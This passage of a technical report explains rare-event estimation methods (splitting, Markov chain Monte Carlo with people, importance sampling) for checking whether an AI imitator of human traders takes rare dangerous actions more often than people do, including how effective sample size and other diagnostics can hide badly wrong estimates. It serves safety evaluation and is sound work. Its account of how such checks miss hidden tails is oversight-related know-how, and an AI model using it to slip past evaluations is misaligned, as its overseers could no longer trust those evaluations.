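Splitting estimates a rare probability as a product of larger ones. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) introduces the idea with coin tosses. A run of 20 heads has a probability of about one in a million, but once the earlier tosses have all come up heads, the next one has a probability of one half. In general, the investigator chooses a series of nested events, $A_1 \supset A_2 \supset \dots \supset A_T = A$, each harder to reach than the last. Then

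$$p = P(A_1)\,P(A_2|A_1)\cdots P(A_T|A_{T-1}).$$

Suppose that the rare event is a simulated trader putting more than half a fund into one stock. The stages could be marks on the way there, such as 20 per cent of the fund, then 25 per cent, and so on:

1. Run 500 trials from the ordinary starting point. Whenever the largest holding reaches the first mark, save the situation at that moment.
2. Start 500 new trials from the saved situations. If there are 50 of them, use each one ten times. Save the situation whenever a trial reaches the second mark.
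3. Repeat until some trials reach the last mark.
4. Calculate the share of trials that succeeded at each stage, and multiply the shares together.

*Bayesian subset simulation* (Bect, Li and Vazquez, 2016) traces this procedure to an old technique for Markovian models, in which the future depends only on the current state. Subset simulation is the version for problems that do not unfold over time. It makes small random changes to each successful sample and keeps the changes that leave the sample within the stage. Investigators usually set the marks as they go, so that the top 10 per cent of samples pass each one. The cross-entropy method sets its temporary thresholds in the same way, but splitting does not require fitting a proposal or calculating importance weights.

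With $m$ trials in a stage of probability $p_t$, the estimated share has a relative variance of $(1-p_t)/(p_t m)$. If the errors in different stages are independent, these variances approximately add up:

$$e^2 \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-p_t}{p_t}.$$

With six stages, each with a probability of 0.1 and 500 trials, the overall probability is $10^{-6}$ and $e^2 \approx 6\times9/500 = 0.108$, so 3,000 trials give a relative error of about 33 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 9 million trials for the same precision. At ten minutes per trial, the staged method would take about three months of full-time work, and plain sampling would take 770 years. For a relative error of 10 per cent, Bect and colleagues calculate that splitting needs 5,400 samples per stage, or about 30,000 evaluations in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

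The number of stages has a fairly small effect on the error. With the same 3,000 trials, three stages with probability 0.01 each would give a relative error of about 54 per cent, and 20 stages with probability 0.5 each would give about 37 per cent. Bect and colleagues cite an analysis in which any stage probability from 0.1 to 0.3 is close to the best choice.

The formula makes splitting look more accurate than it is if some saved situations are much more promising than others. In the six-stage example, the 50 or so trials that complete the last stage would descend from only about 14 of the original 500, even if every situation were equally promising. The accuracy of splitting depends on the shape of the event, although Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, point out that the accuracy of plain Monte Carlo does not. Suppose one in 1,000 of the traders who reach the first mark got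 there by selling options, and these option sellers account for 90 per cent of the final events. In 95 per cent of studies, none of the 50 saved situations would involve options, and the estimate would typically be about a tenth of the true rate. Splitting is still unbiased if investigators fix the marks in advance, but only because a few studies would greatly overestimate the rate.

### Tests on language models

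*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation to measure how often a model's response runs on almost endlessly or gets stuck repeating itself. The method, RARETRAP, only needs to send prompts and read responses. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the internal word representations of a second model, the surrogate. Small changes to the numbers give related prompts, so it can search for prompts that produce longer or more repetitive responses.

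Each run starts with 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them trigger the behaviour, the run stops and reports the share that did. Otherwise it expands the first batch to 1,000 prompts, keeps the top 100, and generates 900 new ones for each further stage. Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with downloadable weights, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

RARETRAP can reportedly estimate these probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. It used only 200 in 16 of the 40 tests on downloadable models, but the behaviour in those tests occurred on at least 16 per cent of prompts, so the estimate came from plain sampling. The rarest events took 3,700 evaluations. In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort wrote at least 6,000 tokens for about one prompt in 4,300. By the formula above, the relative error would be about 17 per cent if the stages were independent, and plain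 sampling would need about 140,000 prompts to match it. The true error is probably larger because many of the later prompts are variations on the same few.

In four test cases, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95 per cent interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. They also warn that ties in the severity score can bias the estimate. Ties could easily occur in a human study, since many participants might place the same number of large orders.

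All of these probabilities refer to the artificial prompts, which are very different from what users write. Replacing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. To estimate an imitator's rate $m$, investigators would have to start from contexts drawn from $D$.

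*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* keeps the prompt fixed and measures the randomness in the model's responses. The method generates many responses in parallel. At regular checkpoints, it groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the event, and gives every group about the same number of continuations. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 partial stories look harmless and 100 look threatening, each with a weight of 0.001. The method generates 500 continuations from each group, and gives each harmless one a weight of 0.0018 and each threatening one a weight of 0.0002, so that each group's total weight stays the same. The total final weight of the responses in which the event occurs is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, however the method forms the groups.

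Good groups are essential for precision, though. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the event was a continuation that a classifier rated as highly toxic. About a million plain samples gave a probability of $1.24\times10^{-5}$. With 14,336 samples, the best grouping, which used the model's internal activations at first and the toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because it is hard to predict from the beginning of a story how toxic it will become. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

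Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of a single estimate was about 1.6 times the true probability. The average over 40 runs was within 4 per cent of the reference value, but that value came from only about 13 toxic stories, so its own relative error is about 28 per cent.

Because every continuation comes from the original model, the samples are still usable if investigators later widen the definition of the event, and this advantage would carry over to human studies. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold for another story, the estimates that used internal activations stayed within about 2 per cent of the reference value. Two methods that sampled from proposals built for the original event gave estimates about 60 per cent too low.

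### Handing a task from one person to another

Splitting would work much the same way with people. The first 500 participants would start a trading task from the beginning, and later participants would continue from situations that earlier ones had reached. Investigators would need to measure only the share of participants who reached each mark.

Splitting can safely copy a language model's half-finished task because the model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far. A person's next action also depends on intentions, memories and temperament, which investigators can't copy to the next participant. With people, splitting therefore gives the right answer only if a new participant who takes over the task is as likely to reach the next stage as the person who brought it to that point.

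Suppose that to make a dangerous gamble, a trader has to raise the fund's borrowing limit and then put all the money into one stock. One trader in 1,000 arrives with this plan and carries out both steps. The others never gamble, but 10 per cent of them raise the limit for ordinary reasons.

In a splitting study, about 10 per cent of the first group would raise the limit. New participants would then take over, and one in 1,000 of them would be the kind of trader who gambles. Multiplying the two shares gives one in 10,000, which is ten times too low. An imitator that matched the human rate would therefore appear to overstate it tenfold. If traders had to take another step before the gamble, and 10 per cent of ordinary traders also took it, the estimate would be about 100 times too low.

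To see where the error comes from, let $u$ stand for the traits that a person brings to the task, $r_1(u)$ for the chance that such a person completes the first stage, and $r_2(u)$ for the chance that they then complete the second. The true rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_1(u)\,r_2(u)] = \mathbb{E}[r_1(u)]\;\mathbb{E}[r_2(u)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(r_1(u),r_2(u)\big).$$

If a randomly chosen person takes over the task between the two stages, the experiment measures only the product of the stages' average completion rates. This estimate is too low whenever people who tend to complete one stage also tend to complete the other, which seems likely for reckless or dishonest behaviour.

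The study can also overestimate the human rate. Suppose 10 per cent of traders borrow money for a payment due the next morning, and none of them would invest it. A newcomer who sees the large cash balance but doesn't know about the payment has a 5 per cent chance of investing all of it in one stock. The study would then estimate a rate of one in 200 for something nobody does. Overestimating is the more dangerous error when checking an imitator, because it hides the imitator's own overestimate.

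Investigators could reduce these errors by giving the newcomer a handover note about the payment, though a note would not make a cautious person reckless. They could also recruit only people who completed the first stage for the second. In the gambling example, about one in 100 of them would be planners, and the estimate would be correct. But this works only for traits that last from one trial to the next, and with 50 people completing the first stage, each would have to do ten trials in the second. Restarting the same person from their own saved situation would preserve more of the hidden state, but they would remember what they did last time.

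A study could also test the assumption directly in the early stages, where success is still common, by letting some participants continue without a handover and comparing their success rate with the newcomers'. Similar rates would give the assumption some support, but it could still fail in later stages, where people with unusual intentions make up more of those still in the task. No published study appears to have used handovers to estimate how often people take a rare action.

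Comparing newcomers with the imitator in each half-finished situation, without the multiplication, is fair if the imitator will also take over tasks that someone else has started. Otherwise, it can make a good imitator look bad. For example, an imitator trained on complete records would correctly learn that about one in 100 traders who raise the limit go on to gamble, but only one in 1,000 newcomers who take over at that point would do so.

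### Sampling from people with two-way choices

Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, found a way to sample from a distribution that exists only in someone's head. The computer shows a person the current option and a random variation on it. The one the person picks becomes the current option for the next round. The person's choice replaces the acceptance formula of ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo.

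The method assumes that people follow the Luce choice rule, under which they choose each option in proportion to its probability. If $\pi(x)$ is the person's probability for option $x$, they switch from $x$ to a new option $x'$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x')+\pi(x)}.$$

If the chain spends a share $\pi(x)$ of its time at $x$, and the computer is as likely to suggest $x'$ from $x$ as $x$ from $x'$, then moves from $x$ to $x'$ occur in proportion to $\pi(x)\pi(x')/(\pi(x)+\pi(x'))$. Swapping $x$ and $x'$ doesn't change this expression, so moves in the two directions balance. Over many rounds, the chain therefore visits each option in proportion to $\pi$, without anyone having to calculate $\pi$.

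To test this, Sanborn and Griffiths taught participants to recognise fish from a fish farm, whose heights followed a normal distribution. They then repeatedly showed two fish and asked which came from the farm. The chains from 40 participants recovered the average height well, but the standard deviations tended to be too large. Sanborn and Griffiths had excluded another eight participants whose chains never crossed, a sign that the chains had not converged.

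The excess spread may arise because people choose more or less consistently than the Luce rule predicts. A common extension raises each probability to a power $\gamma$. The chain then samples from a distribution proportional to $\pi(x)^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below 1 for people who choose more randomly and above 1 for people who nearly always pick the likelier option. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, note that this preserves the order of the probabilities but leaves their relative sizes unknown.

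An unknown $\gamma$ matters little to psychologists who want to know what a typical giraffe looks like, but it is a serious problem for measuring a tail. If the estimated standard deviation of a normal distribution is 20 per cent too large, the estimated probability of a value more than four true standard deviations above the mean is about 14 times too high.

The basic method doesn't make rare events easier to observe either, because a chain that samples correctly visits a one-in-a-million action once in a million rounds. Investigators could instead compare neighbouring actions in a series where each is ten times less likely than the one before. A person who follows the Luce rule would pick the rarer of two neighbours one time in 11. Six comparisons with 500 choices each would measure a ratio of a million to one with a relative error of about 38 per cent, almost as good as splitting with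 the same number of trials. But the exponent $\gamma$ applies at every step. If it were 0.8 instead of 1, the measured ratio would be about 63,000 to one, and the rare action would look about 16 times too common.

The chains may also converge too slowly. According to *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024), a chain can reach every state if participants always have some chance of doing something completely unexpected. This guarantees eventual convergence, but if that chance is one in a million, no study will be long enough. Even when Sanborn and colleagues sampled something as ordinary as people's idea of an apple, the chains mixed poorly, possibly because they rarely crossed between red apples and green ones.

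In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) replaced the two options with a slider, which gives more information per response. Participants adjusted one feature of a colour at a time until it best matched a word such as "lavender", and the next participant continued from there. Passing the chain between people is less of a problem here than in a trading task, because each question makes sense without the chain's history. New participants rated the resulting colours as better matches than those from two-way choices, and averaging ten responses at each step improved the ratings further. But averaging moves the samples towards the most typical answer, so it would remove the unusual responses that must be counted to check an imitator.

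### Choosing from a menu and acting unprompted

Even if people followed the Luce rule exactly, two-way choices would not measure $H(a|x)$, because in ordinary life a person has to think of an unusual action before taking it. Suppose that one trader in 10,000 would think of a certain options scheme, and that one in 100 of those who thought of it would go ahead. The scheme's true rate is one in a million. Traders who see the scheme on a menu don't have to think of it themselves, so about one in 100 would choose it. The study would overestimate the human rate by a factor of 10,000, enough to hide almost any error in the imitator.

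The menu also changes the question from what a person would do to which option better fits a description. Participants in these experiments judged which fish came from the farm or which colour best matched a word. Someone could accurately say which of two trades is more typical of a reckless trader without ever making either. A longer menu would not necessarily bring the task closer to real life, since Sanborn and colleagues report that the Luce rule does not seem to hold as well with more than two options.

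In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) compared the two kinds of task using GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 either wrote down the colour of an object or chose repeatedly between two colours. For a lemon, the most common written colour was about four times as far from the most common human answer as the most common colour reached through choices. Across the whole distribution, choices were closer to the human data for most objects, but written answers were closer for strawberries. The comparison shows that the two methods can give different distributions for the same model, but not which method better predicts what people would produce unprompted, because the human data were averaged responses from a slider task.

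## Why can an importance sampling estimate be badly wrong without warning?

Nobody has shown that splitting or two-way choices can measure rare human actions, so a check of an imitator will probably use importance sampling twice, once over the imitator's outputs to estimate $m$ and once over the contexts that people face to estimate $h$. Both estimates are unbiased, but an unbiased method can still give an answer ten times too low in 99 studies out of 100, if the remaining study overestimates by enough to compensate. Investigators usually run only one study, and its results may not show whether its estimate is too low or too high.

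### Why long outputs are difficult

The number of draws needed for a given relative error depends on the second moment of the weights within the event, $\mathbb{E}_g[\mathbf{1}_A w^2]$, divided by $p^2$. When the proposal is an altered copy of a language model, the weight of an output is a product with one factor for each token:

$$w(a)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{M(a_\ell\,|\,x,a_{<\ell})}{g(a_\ell\,|\,x,a_{<\ell})}.$$

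Yang and colleagues point out that modest differences at single tokens can therefore build up into wildly uneven weights. A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that under the proposal the logarithm of each factor is an independent normal variable with standard deviation $s$. Its mean must be $-s^2/2$, because weights always average 1 over draws from the proposal. After $L$ tokens, the log-weight has mean $-Ls^2/2$ and variance $Ls^2$, so

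$$\mathbb{E}_g[w^2]=\exp\!\big(-Ls^2+2Ls^2\big)=e^{Ls^2}.$$

With $s=0.1$, the proposal typically changes a token's probability by about 10 per cent, which few people would notice in the text. But over 1,000 tokens the second moment is $e^{10}$, so about 22,000 draws from the proposal are worth one draw from the imitator. This number is 2.7 at 100 tokens and 485 million at 2,000. Halving $s$ to 0.05 reduces the 1,000-token number to 12.

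The same factor applies within a rare event if the weights vary as much there. If half of a proposal's draws fall in the event, a relative error of 10 per cent requires 100 draws when the weights there are equal, but 4.4 million when they are as uneven as in the 1,000-token example.

Most of these draws contribute almost nothing. The median weight in the example is 0.007, and half of the expected total comes from the roughly 1 in 1,300 draws with a weight above 148. Two-thirds of studies with 500 draws would contain no such draw and would probably give an estimate that is too low.

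In practice the factors are not independent, and a well-trained proposal concentrates its changes on the few tokens that matter. But Yang and colleagues demonstrated their efficiency gains only on outputs of up to 50 tokens, and an imitator that acts as an agent may write thousands.

### How many samples are enough?

The variance is not a perfect guide to the required sample size, because it can be enormous, or even infinite, when nearly every study would give an accurate answer. Chatterjee and Diaconis looked instead for the sample size at which the estimate is probably close to the truth. For a rare event, their answer is roughly

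$$n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(g^*\|g)},$$

where $g^*$ is the target conditioned on the event. The divergence is the average, over true events, of the logarithm of $w(a)/p$. A true event here means an action drawn from $g^*$, so that it occurs in the proportions in which the target produces it. With many times more samples than this, the expected relative error is small. With many times fewer, the estimate is probably well below the truth.

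For plain Monte Carlo the divergence is $\log(1/p)$, so the rule gives $1/p$ samples, enough to expect one event. In the earlier example of a normal variable exceeding 4, the proposal centred at 8 has a divergence of about 8.6 nats, so the rule gives 5,200 samples. This matches the earlier finding that only one draw in 5,000 lands where most of the event's probability lies.

The same example shows why the variance can mislead. Suppose the cross-entropy method can adjust both the mean and the standard deviation of the normal proposal. The best fit to the event has a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Its divergence is only 0.38 nats, so by this rule a handful of samples should come close. Yet the estimate's variance is infinite, because the proposal's tail falls off much faster than the target's and the weights grow without limit far above 4. A study with 10,000 draws would typically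 miss less than 1 per cent of the probability. Li and colleagues use this kind of example to explain why, when a cross-entropy sampler was run on a harder problem, the reported error was small in most runs and very large in a few.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule is precise only if the log-weights of true events cluster around their average. In the 1,000-token example, the divergence between the imitator and the proposal is 5 nats, so the rule suggests 148 draws. But the log-weights have a standard deviation of 3.2, which is a factor of 24 in the weights themselves. A study with 148 draws would typically miss about three-quarters of the total weight.

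Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced the rule with an exact condition. The ratio of the estimate to the truth converges to 1 if and only if

$$\frac{w(a)}{n\,p}\;\to\;0 \quad\text{in probability, for } a \text{ drawn from } g^*.$$

If the proposal produced the action $a$, that one draw would add $w(a)/n$ to the estimate. The condition requires this addition to be small compared with the true probability $p$ when $a$ is a typical true event. The theorem also covers a series of problems in which the event becomes rarer and the proposal changes with it. For plain Monte Carlo the weight is 1, and the condition reduces to the familiar requirement that the expected number of events, $np$, be large.

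The two results differ because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weight over all true events, so small weights in one part of the event can offset huge ones in another. The exact condition does not allow this, because it must hold for all but a vanishing share of true events. The weights in that share can be arbitrarily large.

Beh and colleagues also prove that the estimate can fail to converge even as the expected number of hits, or draws that land in the event, grows without limit. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a sampler with half as many hits as another had more than twice the effective sample size, 1,942 compared with 892 out of 10,000 draws.

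### An event with a hidden part

Suppose an imitator of human traders gambles dangerously by borrowing heavily once in a million decisions and by using options nine times in a million. The true rate $p$ of dangerous gambles is therefore $10^{-5}$. When the investigators searched for a proposal, they found only the borrowing, so half of the proposal's draws are gambles with borrowed money and one in 100,000 is a gamble with options.

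Each borrowing draw has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5=2\times10^{-6}$, and each options draw has a weight of $9\times10^{-6}/10^{-5}=0.9$. A study with 1,000 draws has a 99 per cent chance of containing no options draw. It will then contain about 500 borrowing draws, and the estimate will be

$$\hat p\approx\frac{500\times 2\times10^{-6}}{1000}=10^{-6}.$$

This estimate is a tenth of the true rate, but its reported relative error is about 3 per cent because the investigators see only that the event occurred 500 times with equal weights.

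In the remaining 1 per cent of studies, an options draw appears and adds $0.9/1000$ to the estimate, which becomes about $9\times10^{-4}$, or 90 times the true rate. The average estimate over all studies equals the true rate, but almost no individual study comes within a factor of nine of it.

The weight of 0.9 would not attract attention by itself, since ordinary outputs have weights of about 2 under this proposal. A defensive mixture, which caps the weights by taking some draws from the original distribution, would not help much here for the same reason. What matters is the size of the weight relative to $np$, which is 0.01. If we draw a true event from the imitator, there is a 90 per cent chance that it involves options, and then

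$$\frac{w(a)}{n\,p}=\frac{0.9}{1000\times10^{-5}}=90.$$

The exact condition requires this number to be close to zero. Reducing it to 1 takes 90,000 draws, and reducing it to 0.01 takes nine million. The KL rule is less strict, because the borrowing draws bring down the average log-weight. It sets the sample size at about 24,500, but 78 per cent of studies of that size would still contain no options draw.

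By the variance formula, importance sampling with this proposal needs 8.1 million draws for a relative error of 10 per cent, while plain Monte Carlo needs 10 million. The proposal seems to make the event 50,000 times more common, but it reduces the number of draws needed by less than a fifth.

### What the usual checks reveal

The following table shows the results of three common checks on a study of 1,000 draws in this example.

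| | No options draw (99% of studies) | One options draw (1% of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate divided by true rate | 0.1 | 90 |
| Reported relative error | 3% | 100% |
| Effective sample size among event draws | 500 | 1 |
| Largest draw's share of the estimate | 0.2% | 99.9% |

All three checks give excellent results when the estimate is ten times too low. They show a problem only after a sample lands in the part the proposal had been missing, and by then the estimate is far too high.

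The reported error is calculated from the same draws as the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this makes it unsafe as a test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a single sample size, the same for every target and proposal, by which the reported variance has probably fallen below that tolerance. Since some problems need far more samples, a small reported variance can't show that a study used enough. The theorem is mainly a proof of principle, because the sample size it gives for a tolerance of 0.1 is about $10^{303}$. But they also found the problem in a simple example with binomial distributions, where the reported error stayed fairly small and misrepresented the actual error.

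**Effective sample size.** The usual formula is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of draws if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. For a rare event, investigators should include only draws that land in the event. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the formula depends on approximations that rarely hold, and that a low value is a sign of trouble but a high value does not imply good behaviour. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), when a normal proposal has the wrong mean, the formula overstates the true effective sample size, and the gap grows as the proposal moves away from the target.

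*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) describes the hidden-part problem in neural samplers, which are networks trained to draw from a distribution given only its formula. One artificial sampler reproduced a single component of an eight-component target and missed 87 per cent of the probability, yet its effective sample size was 99 per cent of the maximum. Networks that had learned two of the eight components missed 78 to 87 per cent of the probability, with effective sample sizes of 91 to 97 per cent of the maximum. Xu proves that if a sampler matches the target perfectly within some region and never leaves it, the effective sample size is at its maximum no matter how much probability lies outside. A sampler that fits only a small part of the target well gets a higher effective sample size than a poor one that scatters its draws widely.

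The relative variance of $n$ observed weights also cannot exceed $n-1$, a limit it reaches when one draw has all the weight, as Sanz-Alonso (2016) shows in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*. In the options example, the true relative variance is about 81,000, but an estimate from 1,000 draws cannot exceed 999. For cases where the variance is infinite, Sanz-Alonso suggests an alternative effective sample size based on the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. This measure would also give a perfect score to 500 borrowing draws with equal weights.

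One remedy is to compare the draws with independent samples from the target. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) reports the effective sample size and a measure of how much of a reference set the sampler reaches. For a rare event, the reference set would have to contain true examples of the event from the imitator, which plain sampling seldom produces.

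Another check is to average the weights of all the draws, inside and outside the event, which should give 1. Xu shows that a shortfall equals the share of the target that the proposal cannot reach. This check could detect a proposal that misses most ordinary outputs, but in the options example the missed part is only nine millionths of the total, too little to show up in the average.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples of the same size. A value below about 0.01 would suggest that the sample is large enough. This check detected the failure in their binomial example. But they also give a counterexample very like the options case, in which the target puts half its probability on one point out of $N$ and the proposal draws all $N$ points with equal probability. Until the proposal draws that point, the observed weights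 are all the same, so the check can pass even though the sample has missed half the target's probability.

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, use the largest weights in a sample to predict how the unseen ones are distributed. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to the largest $n/5$ or $3\sqrt n$ of the $n$ weights, whichever is fewer. Its estimated shape, $\hat k$, measures how slowly the tail decays. The weights have a finite variance if the true shape is below 0.5, and no finite mean if it is 1 or more. The method then replaces the largest weights with the values expected from the fitted tail, capped at the largest weight observed. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. They found the results useful in practice up to a $\hat k$ of about 0.7 and unreliable above it.

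Later work has made the limit stricter for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the smaller of 0.7 and $1-1/\log_{10} n$. This limit is 0.67 for 1,000 draws and reaches 0.7 at about 2,200 draws.

This check works well for the long outputs described earlier. With 1,000 draws and 1,000 tokens, $\hat k$ would typically be above 1, the effective sample size would be about ten, and the largest weight would make up about 30 per cent of the total. These weights vary smoothly, so the largest ones in the sample give a fair idea of the larger ones that were not drawn. In the options example, however, the borrowing weights contain no information about the options weight. If they vary slightly around $2\times10^{-6}$, the fitted tail will be light and $\hat k$ will be low. Smoothing cannot help, because it never raises a weight above the largest one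 observed.

Investigators also have to choose which weights to check. When the estimate is of a quantity $f$ that can be zero, Vehtari and colleagues recommend multiplying each weight by $\sqrt{1+f^2}$. For a rare event, $f$ is 1 inside the event and 0 outside, so the multiplier is at most 1.41. That is too small to help in the options example, where ordinary outputs have weights about a million times larger than those of the borrowing draws and would still fill the whole fitted tail. Fitting the tail to the event draws alone avoids this problem.

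Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, explain that $\hat k$ can detect a heavy tail in the weights but cannot show how large the error is if the tail ends at an unknown point. An imitator has only finitely many outputs of a given length, so its weights have a maximum and a finite variance if the proposal gives each output some probability. Vehtari and Bockting also cite calculations that stayed close to a reference value although $\hat k$ was above 0.7. Their own method estimates the error directly and adds separate tests of that estimate, because an error estimate made from the same draws can fail for the same reasons as the result it is meant to check.

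**Repeated runs.** If the investigators repeat the 1,000-draw study 20 times with the same proposal, there is an 82 per cent chance that no run contains an options draw. The 20 estimates will then agree to within a few per cent, but all will be ten times too low. If one run contains an options draw, its estimate will be about 900 times the others. The investigators would lose their only evidence of 90 per cent of the event's probability if they discarded that estimate as an outlier or reported the median. Including it makes the average 4.6 times too high, but they can then see that the proposal is inadequate.

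Repeating the search for a proposal from different starting points is more informative. A search that found options instead of borrowing would probably give an estimate of about $9\times10^{-6}$, and the disagreement with $10^{-6}$ would be easy to notice. This check fails if every search ends in the same place. In one of Xu's tests, a search for missing regions found the same four of eight regions whether it used a quarter of its budget or all of it, so the result looked complete.

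Yang and colleagues measure an estimate's error in factors of ten, as $|\log_{10}(\hat p/p)|$, and report the quantile log error, the value that 95 per cent of repeated runs stay below. They prefer this to the mean squared relative error, which depends heavily on rare overestimates that may not appear in a limited number of runs. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the squared relative error, even if it is a million times too low, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. For one word with a probability of about $10^{-10}$, their estimates were the worst in the comparison, yet showed the largest improvement over plain sampling when judged by mean squared error.

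The options example has the same problem. In 100 runs of 1,000 draws, there is a 37 per cent chance that no options draw appears. If none does, the mean squared relative error would be 0.81, compared with an expected 100 for plain sampling. The proposal would seem more than 100 times better than plain sampling, although its true advantage is a factor of about 1.2. The quantile log error would be 1, correctly showing that the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten.

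But the quantile log error requires the true probability, so it can test a method only on events whose rates investigators already know. If they used the median of their own estimates instead, the error they calculated in this example would be close to zero. The measure also ignores the worst 5 per cent of runs, including the 1 per cent in this example whose estimates are 90 times too high.

Better checks cannot close this gap completely. Yang and colleagues note that observed weights do not prove that a proposal covers event paths that have not appeared. Xu proves more generally that, for continuous distributions, after any finite number of evaluations at limited precision there are two targets that look the same at every point examined, even though a sampler may cover almost all of one and miss almost all of the other. A language model has a finite number of possible outputs, but far too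 many to examine, so the practical difficulty is the same.

### Errors in the imitator's rate and in the human rate

An undetected underestimate of $m$ makes an imitator look safer than it is. Suppose people take the dangerous gamble once in a million decisions and the imitator takes it once in 100,000, so the true overstatement ratio is 10. If the study of the imitator misses the options gambles, its estimate of $m$ will be one in a million, and the imitator will appear to match people exactly. A quantilizer built on it could then take the gamble ten times as often as its designers expect.

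In this case a plain sample would expose the mistake. A million ordinary outputs should contain about ten gambles, most of them through options, rather than the one implied by the estimate. A small model can produce a million outputs quickly, but if all the rates were 10,000 times lower, the same check would take it more than a year.

An undetected underestimate of $h$ has the opposite effect. Suppose people gamble 10 per cent of the time in one context out of 100,000, such as just after a heavy loss, and nine times in a million decisions everywhere else. The true human rate is again about $10^{-5}$. A study places 900 people in the risky context and 100 in ordinary ones. About 90 people gamble in the risky context, and there is a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody gambles in the ordinary ones. If nobody does, the estimate of $h$ is about $10^{-6}$, with a reported relative error of about 10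 per cent. The overstatement ratio is then ten times too high, and the developers may reject or retrain a good imitator.

The dangerous error in $h$ is an overestimate. If one of the 100 people in ordinary contexts gambles, that trial has a weight of about 10 and raises the estimate to 0.01, which is 1,000 times the true rate and would hide almost any exaggeration by the imitator. This error is rare, and investigators could detect it because the effective sample size would fall to about 1. The dangerous error in $m$ is an underestimate, which is common and gives no such warning.

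The investigators also know much more about the gaps in a human study, because they chose the contexts themselves. They know before the study starts that ordinary contexts make up nearly all real use and will get only 100 trials. If none of those trials produces a gamble, the rule of three shows only that the rate in ordinary contexts is probably below 3 per cent. This gives an upper limit on $h$ of about 0.03, so the study has obviously not measured the overall rate, whatever the reported error. With an imitator's outputs, nobody can list in advance the kinds of action that a proposal has neglected.

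## What makes a proposal distribution trustworthy?

A proposal's draws may not show what it has missed, so investigators have to judge it largely by how they built it. They need to know its sampling probabilities exactly, match the contexts to real use, tune the proposal on separate data, and give every important part of the event a minimum chance of being sampled.

### Exact sampling probabilities

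An importance weight is an output's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal, so any error in the proposal's probability affects the estimate. Small errors in each token's probability multiply over a long output. Suppose the software that generates text and the software that scores it round numbers differently, so that the proposal's recorded probability for every token is 1 per cent too low. Over 500 tokens, the recorded probability of the whole output is about 150 times too low, which makes its weight about 150 times too high. More draws would not correct this error, but investigators could detect it because the average weight over all draws would be about 150 instead of 1.

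It can be hard to notice that a proposal can't produce some actions at all. Developers often set a language model to ignore its least likely tokens at each step. If the proposal runs with this setting and the imitator doesn't, the estimate leaves out every tail action that contains such a token, however large the sample. For this reason, Angell and colleagues require a proposal to give some probability to every output that the target model can produce.

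In a human study, the relevant probabilities are those of the trials people complete. Suppose 1 per cent of traders would gamble after a heavy loss, but the more cautious half of the participants find the task unpleasant and leave. The study would then estimate $h$ in these contexts at 2 per cent, double the true rate, and any overstatement by the imitator, measured as a ratio to $h$, would appear half as large as it is.

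### Contexts that match real use

The weights correct for the difference between $g(x)$ and $D(x)$, but not for a difference between $D(x)$ and real use. Angell and colleagues' tests of reworded requests show how much this can matter. Even a perfect measurement of the rate for the original wording could be no guide to what happens when users phrase the request differently.

An agent can also change $D$ by acting. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that the situations a learner meets in use may come to look nothing like those in its training. Suppose heavy losses precede one in 100,000 recorded decisions, and the imitator gambles 10 per cent of the time after such losses, so its overall rate is one in a million. If a quantilizer's trades lead to heavy losses before one decision in 1,000, the imitator's overall rate in the new contexts is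 one in 10,000. The overstatement ratio within each context stays the same, so context-by-context comparisons are more reliable under such a shift than overall rates are.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that ruling out any shift would require an exact model of the whole relevant future, which developers could run repeatedly during training. Nobody has such a model, so investigators should expect to revise $D$. They can often do this without new trials because, as Hesterberg (1995) notes in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, a single set of draws can be used for many target distributions. Investigators who recorded $g(x)$ can recompute the weights for a new $D$, provided the old study included a reasonable number of trials in the newly common contexts.

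### Separate data for tuning

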